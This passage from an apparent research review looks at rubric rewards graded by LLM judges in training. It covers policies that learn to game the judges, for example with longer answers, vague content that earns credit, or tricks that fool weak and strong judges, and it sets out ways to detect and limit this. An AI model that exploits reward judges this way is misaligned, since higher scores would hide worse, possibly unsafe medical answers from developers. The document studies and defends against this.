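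In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the last step, so a developer who relied on it would never have stopped early. The gap also correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more in each run, although two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway. The match in timing is stronger evidence, and it also held for the larger policies. However, the gap doesn't show which criteria the judge gets wrong, and using it means accepting the rubric as the definition of a good answer.

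### Correct verdicts on worse answers

The study's second result concerns the rubric. The researchers had the panel compare answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
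|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. (In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, part of a similar reversal came from how the criteria were combined.)

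A model can learn to score higher without giving better replies even when every verdict is right, which makes this a problem of validity. Suppose a reply to the parent of a sick baby adds two real warning signs and a wrong dose of paracetamol. The judge credits the warning signs, and if no criterion covers doses, the total goes up. That total could still be perfectly reliable, and a more accurate judge would only apply the incomplete rubric more consistently.

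The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it appear. Judges grading without a rubric had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which counts against the trained model's style. No human experts compared the answers. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points lower. The researchers connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but these judges never saw a rubric, so they can't have reacted to its balance.

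### A better judge

Replacing the weak judge is the remedy with the best evidence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut wrong credits to about a seventh and stopped them from rising. It also reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, but the direction of the effect was the same in both subjects.

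A judge's accuracy before training is still a rough guide to how well it will work in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. They also cite a checker that was far more accurate than the usual one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that judges' agreement scores did not reflect how useful they were in training. Policies trained with the better judges also learned to mislead the stronger reference judge as well.

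A developer can also train the judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of wrong passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen without it. A new search still found tricks that worked on the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Fan and Yoon change the judge's task so that it scores three things for each criterion: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion gets the lowest of the three scores, so a response scored 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for presence gets at most 0.1. This helps only if the judge, when asked directly, notices that the content is missing.

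The full method also revises criteria and weights during training. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 10.6 with ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, about half of the gain. Dr. GRPO with an unchanged rubric scored 13.3. With one run per method, these differences are too small to show that the checks are worthwhile.

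### A mixed panel

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a trick that fooled one would usually fail on the others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

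effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 points.

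At the same correlation, a panel of three judges would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent votes, so the unanimous rejections in Mahmoud and colleagues' study are weaker confirmation than three independent rejections would be. But Kohli's judges weren't applying rubrics, and the correlation may differ for judges that do.

The best evidence from training comes from *Judging the Judges*. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the average of two judges' marks, and it scored between the policies trained with either judge alone. Their best HealthBench score, 0.364, came from combining confidence weighting with a disagreement filter, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges. Without the filter, training with the same two judges gave a score of 0.330, below the 0.339 from the best single judge. On science questions with known answers, the improvement over the best single judge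 was 0.6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

Disagreement between judges is therefore more useful than their average. But it can only expose errors that the judges don't share, and training rewards the errors that both miss. If both judges accept vague remarks about age as a question about age, the filter keeps those responses and the policy learns to write more of them.

### Fresh expert labels

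Experts who grade the policy's newest answers can catch errors that all the judges share. None of these studies had experts do this during a run with rubric rewards. The nearest test is the arithmetic experiment, in which Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue runs that would otherwise have stalled, but runs that would have collapsed needed it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trick, but did so alongside correct answers.

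For a rubric reward, that would take an impractical number of expert verdicts. Suppose a run has 475 steps, each with 64 prompts, eight responses per prompt and ten criteria. To grade one step in ten, experts would have to give about 240,000 verdicts, four times as many as physicians gave in the HealthBench data.

Choosing carefully what to label could reduce the number of labels needed. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study of models trained on their own majority answers, in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose the problems at random. With a rubric, newly credited criteria are an obvious target. If experts checked 100 of them every 25 steps, each from a different prompt, the estimated share of wrong credits would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise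 from 39% to 65%, and would require 1,900 labels over 475 steps.

A developer who sees such a rise can stop the run, replace the judge or rewrite the criteria that the policy exploits. Fan and Yoon tried rewriting the criteria, using a panel of models in place of experts, and accepted a new wording only if it made the judge agree more closely with the panel. Their results suggest that such repairs have to continue throughout training. A new policy trained from the start with the final rubric scored 9.0 on the hard HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 for the policy trained while the rubric was being revised.

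Expert verdicts on single criteria would still not reveal the wrong dose of paracetamol, because no criterion mentions it. To find such failures, experts also have to compare whole answers from before and during training without looking at the rubric.

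## What reliability evidence do rubric-reward papers report, and what would be enough?

Expert checks on new responses, comparisons of whole answers and a second judge are all feasible, but papers that propose rubric rewards report them unevenly. The table below covers nine papers from July 2025 to November 2026. Each proposes a way to write, judge or combine criteria that was used to train at least one policy. Seven appeared in earlier sections under the names used here, and the other two are new. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer questions drawn from scientific documents. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternated between training a rubric writer and training a judge. The selection isn't random, and it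 leaves out studies of reward hacking because their purpose is to check the judge.

| Paper | Judge checked against people | Repeated verdicts | Second judge | Source of the weights | Training runs | Check as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | On pairs of whole answers | Not reported | Trains with several judges | A model's labels, with numbers set by hand | Not reported | Not reported |
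| Xu and colleagues | On pairs of whole answers | Two orders in training, five votes in tests | Trains with a rival reward model | None (the judge weighs the criteria) | Not reported | Benchmarks after each of three rounds |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | No, as the paper states | Not reported | No, as the paper states | A model | One | Same judge on held-out prompts |
| Yu and colleagues | No, against other models' labels | Not reported | Other models supply the labels | Models | Not reported | Benchmarks every 100 steps |
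| Lv and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Regrades final answers | The rubrics, with fixed factors for dependencies | Three | People compare final answers |
| Loye and colleagues | Not reported | Programs check nearly all criteria | Not reported | Comparison of trained models | Extra runs only after a collapse | Not reported |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Not reported | One verdict each | Not reported | Estimated from verdicts | One per condition | Criteria refitted to new verdicts |
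| Yang and colleagues | On pairs of whole answers | Not reported | Tests five judges | A model's comparisons | Not reported | Not reported |
| *RAR²* | On single criteria | Five | Compares several judges | The benchmarks' expert rubrics | Three | Tracks stability; experts compare final answers |

"Not reported" means that a paper describes no such check in its methods or main results. The team may still have run one, or described it in an appendix.

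### What the reported checks can support

Only *RAR²* compares the judge's decisions on single criteria with experts' decisions. Three other papers test whether the judge gives the better of two whole answers a higher score. For example, Gunjal and colleagues took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, made a worse copy of each, and counted how often judges scored the original higher. This shows that a judge can detect deliberate damage. But it could do so while getting many individual criteria wrong, and the responses in a rollout group may differ in subtler ways.

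Yu and colleagues report that their judge is 95.0% accurate, measured against labels decided by a vote among several leading models. The judge's training labels also came from such models, so if the models share a mistake, the judge learns it and the test counts it as correct.

Their audit of 1,000 deliberately bad responses is more informative. The judge wrongly gave credit to 1.5% of irrelevant responses, 5.6% of wrong but plausible ones, and 11.5% of those that reasoned about the question without giving a final answer. When the researchers removed the program that checks extracted values, accuracy on ordinary responses rose slightly, to 95.3%, but the error rate on responses with no final answer rose to 15.1%. A developer who chose by accuracy on ordinary responses would therefore have picked the version that is easier to exploit.

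Using one judge for both training and evaluation leaves a similar gap in the evidence. In the study by Bhattarai and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B was the judge for both, and the policy's score on held-out prompts rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The researchers acknowledge that this gain doesn't rule out tricks that work only on that judge. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no judge, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, which is independent evidence of improvement. However, the starting score is about what guessing among four options would give, so some of the gain could come from learning to answer in the expected format.

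Several papers average repeated evaluations of one trained model, which is easy to mistake for repeated training. Gunjal and colleagues average ten such evaluations in their science results, and Yazdani and colleagues average over three sampling seeds. Neither average shows how much retraining the model would change the result. Suppose scores vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, close to the spread *RAR²* reports over three runs for plain rubric rewards on HealthBench. With one training run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 points, so a gain of 1.7 points is two standard errors. With three training runs per method, the standard error is 0.49 points, and the same gain is about three and a half standard errors.

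The choice of which runs and checkpoints to report also affects how reliable the results are. Loye and colleagues repeated training only when a model collapsed into repetitive text or stopped calling tools, and reported a collapse only if two further runs also collapsed. The repeated runs are good evidence that the collapses were real, but they don't show how much successful runs vary. Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on the 15 test benchmarks. They did this for both methods, so the comparison is fairly even, but both scores are probably too high.

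Documenting where the weights came from doesn't show that they help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. The difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the labels help.

### What to put on record

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, from November 2026, offers a starting point. Its grading logs record the judge's name and version, the date, the prompts and the sampling settings. The study follows two reporting checklists for medical AI, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, and its authors fixed the grading procedure before evaluating any model. A rubric-reward paper needs a longer record, because the policy adapts to the judge. A one-page datasheet could contain:

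- the judge's version, instructions and settings, the number of verdicts per criterion, and the rule for unreadable output
- who wrote the criteria and weights, and who checked them
- the four counts of matching and differing verdicts, for judge against experts and expert against expert, by type of criterion
- the reliability of rewards within rollout groups, with the sources of error it covers
- the model and training step that produced the graded responses
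- the judge used for the final evaluation, and whether it also gave rewards
- the number of training runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint

Bhattarai and colleagues publish nearly everything in the first item, including the sampling temperature (0.1). These details let others repeat the grading, but they aren't evidence that the verdicts are right, and the paper accordingly calls them safeguards.

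### An acceptance rule and its weak point

The clinical benchmark applies the acceptance rule described earlier, which accepts a judge if its macro-F1 is at least the physicians' lower quartile or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The benchmark's judge, gpt-oss-120b, also gave the rewards in *RAR²*. On 1,296 verdicts about 159 cases, the judge scored 0.930, with an interval from 0.915 to 0.945. The whole interval is above the physicians' average of 0.904, so it passed.

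The judge scored below the physicians in only one of six groups of criteria, but that group covers dangerous errors, such as misusing a threshold or altering a test result, and one such error removes all the points for a case. On these criteria, the judge scored 0.906 and the physicians 0.930. The judge's interval, 0.825 to 0.970, includes the physicians' average, so the rule would accept the judge here too, although its true score could be 0.10 lower than theirs.

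A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to be no more than, say, 0.05 below the physicians' average. The judge would still pass overall but fail on dangerous errors, and a wide interval from a small study would count against the judge instead of in its favour. Nobody has validated the 0.05 margin for training.

All 1,296 verdicts are on answers from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A reliability test of a training reward should use responses from the policy being trained, sampled at more than one point in the run.

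### A study for one training run

The following design, small enough to accompany a single training run, uses 40 prompts kept out of training. Each prompt has eight criteria, close to the average of 7.5 in Gunjal and colleagues' datasets. For longer rubrics, the experts would grade every gate and a random selection of the other criteria, but the results would then apply only to those criteria, not to the total reward.

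Before training, the policy generates four responses to each of the 40 prompts. With eight criteria per prompt, this gives 1,280 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The policy generates two new responses to each prompt halfway through training and two more near the end, adding 640 cases each time. Two experts independently grade all 2,560 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements.

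| Part | Amount | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts grade every case | 5,120 verdicts, plus 512 if they disagree on a fifth | Agreement between experts, and the gold labels |
| Two judges from different companies grade the starting responses, with six wordings and two repeats | 30,720 verdicts | How much error comes from the judge, the wording and chance |
| The same judges grade the later responses, with the training wording and two repeats | 5,120 verdicts | Whether wrong passes become more common |
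| Two experts compare a starting answer with a later one, without the rubric | 160 comparisons | Whether a higher reward means a better answer |

At four minutes per response, grading would take each of the two main experts about 21 hours. The judge would give 35,840 verdicts, as many as in seven training steps with 64 prompts, eight responses per prompt and ten criteria per response. Six wordings is the low end of what Kishore recommends, and two repeats are the minimum for measuring stability.

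The gold labels also allow the pairwise test suggested earlier for GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt that differ on a criterion. There are 320 prompt-criterion combinations. If the starting responses differ on 30% of them, 96 are usable. For a judge that ranks the better response higher 80% of the time, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points. Ties count as half correct, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%.

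Suppose half the responses fail a typical criterion and the judge initially wrongly passes 10% of those. The judge's errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated, so the team should calculate standard errors by resampling whole prompts, as the clinical benchmark does with its cases. If this makes the standard error 1.5 times as large, the study would detect a rise in the wrong-pass rate to 20%, but probably not to 13%.

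Gates need more evidence than this design provides. Even if the judge correctly rejects all 80 unsafe responses, its true rate of wrong passes could be almost 4%. The team can add responses with the required sentence deleted, which need only a quick check because their gold label is known in advance.

Researchers can use the same verdicts to check for length bias. In the clinical benchmark, asking models for longer answers raised scores by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters. The judge may favor length, or longer answers may meet more of the criteria. Comparing the judge's and experts' scores on the same long and short responses distinguishes these explanations.

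### Which results should change the run?

The team should set its limits before seeing the results. The limits below differ in how well anyone has tested them.

| Result | Response | Basis of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' kappa with each other is below 0.60 on a type of criterion | Rewrite those criteria or leave them out | Convention from essay scoring, not validated for training |
| The judge's kappa with the gold labels is below 0.70 | Change the judge or its instructions before training | Convention from essay scoring, not validated for training |
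| The interval for ordering differing pairs includes 50% | Don't train on that type of criterion with this judge | Not clearly better than guessing |
| Reliability within groups is below 0.5 | Average more verdicts or remove unstable criteria | *RAR²* tested a similar limit in training, for single criteria only |
| An unsafe response passes a gate in both repeats | Rewrite the gate or have a program check it | Judgement about acceptable harm |
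| Wrong passes rise by more than two standard errors | Pause, find the criteria involved, and repair them or replace the judge | Statistical convention; the harmful size of a rise is unknown |
| Experts prefer the starting answer on at least 26 of 40 prompts | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and revise the rubric | Statistical convention; chance alone does this about 4% of the time |

Between expert checks, both judges can grade new responses to the 40 prompts at every checkpoint, for 1,280 verdicts each time. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the team should bring the next expert check forward. It shouldn't replace the training judge on this evidence alone, because the second judge may be wrong.

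This study evaluates the reward in one run. A paper that claims one reward works better than another also needs several training runs with each. Three is common, but it is not a validated minimum. The expert checks could be smaller in the additional runs, but omitting them would be risky because a policy may learn to exploit a flaw in the reward in one run but not in the next.
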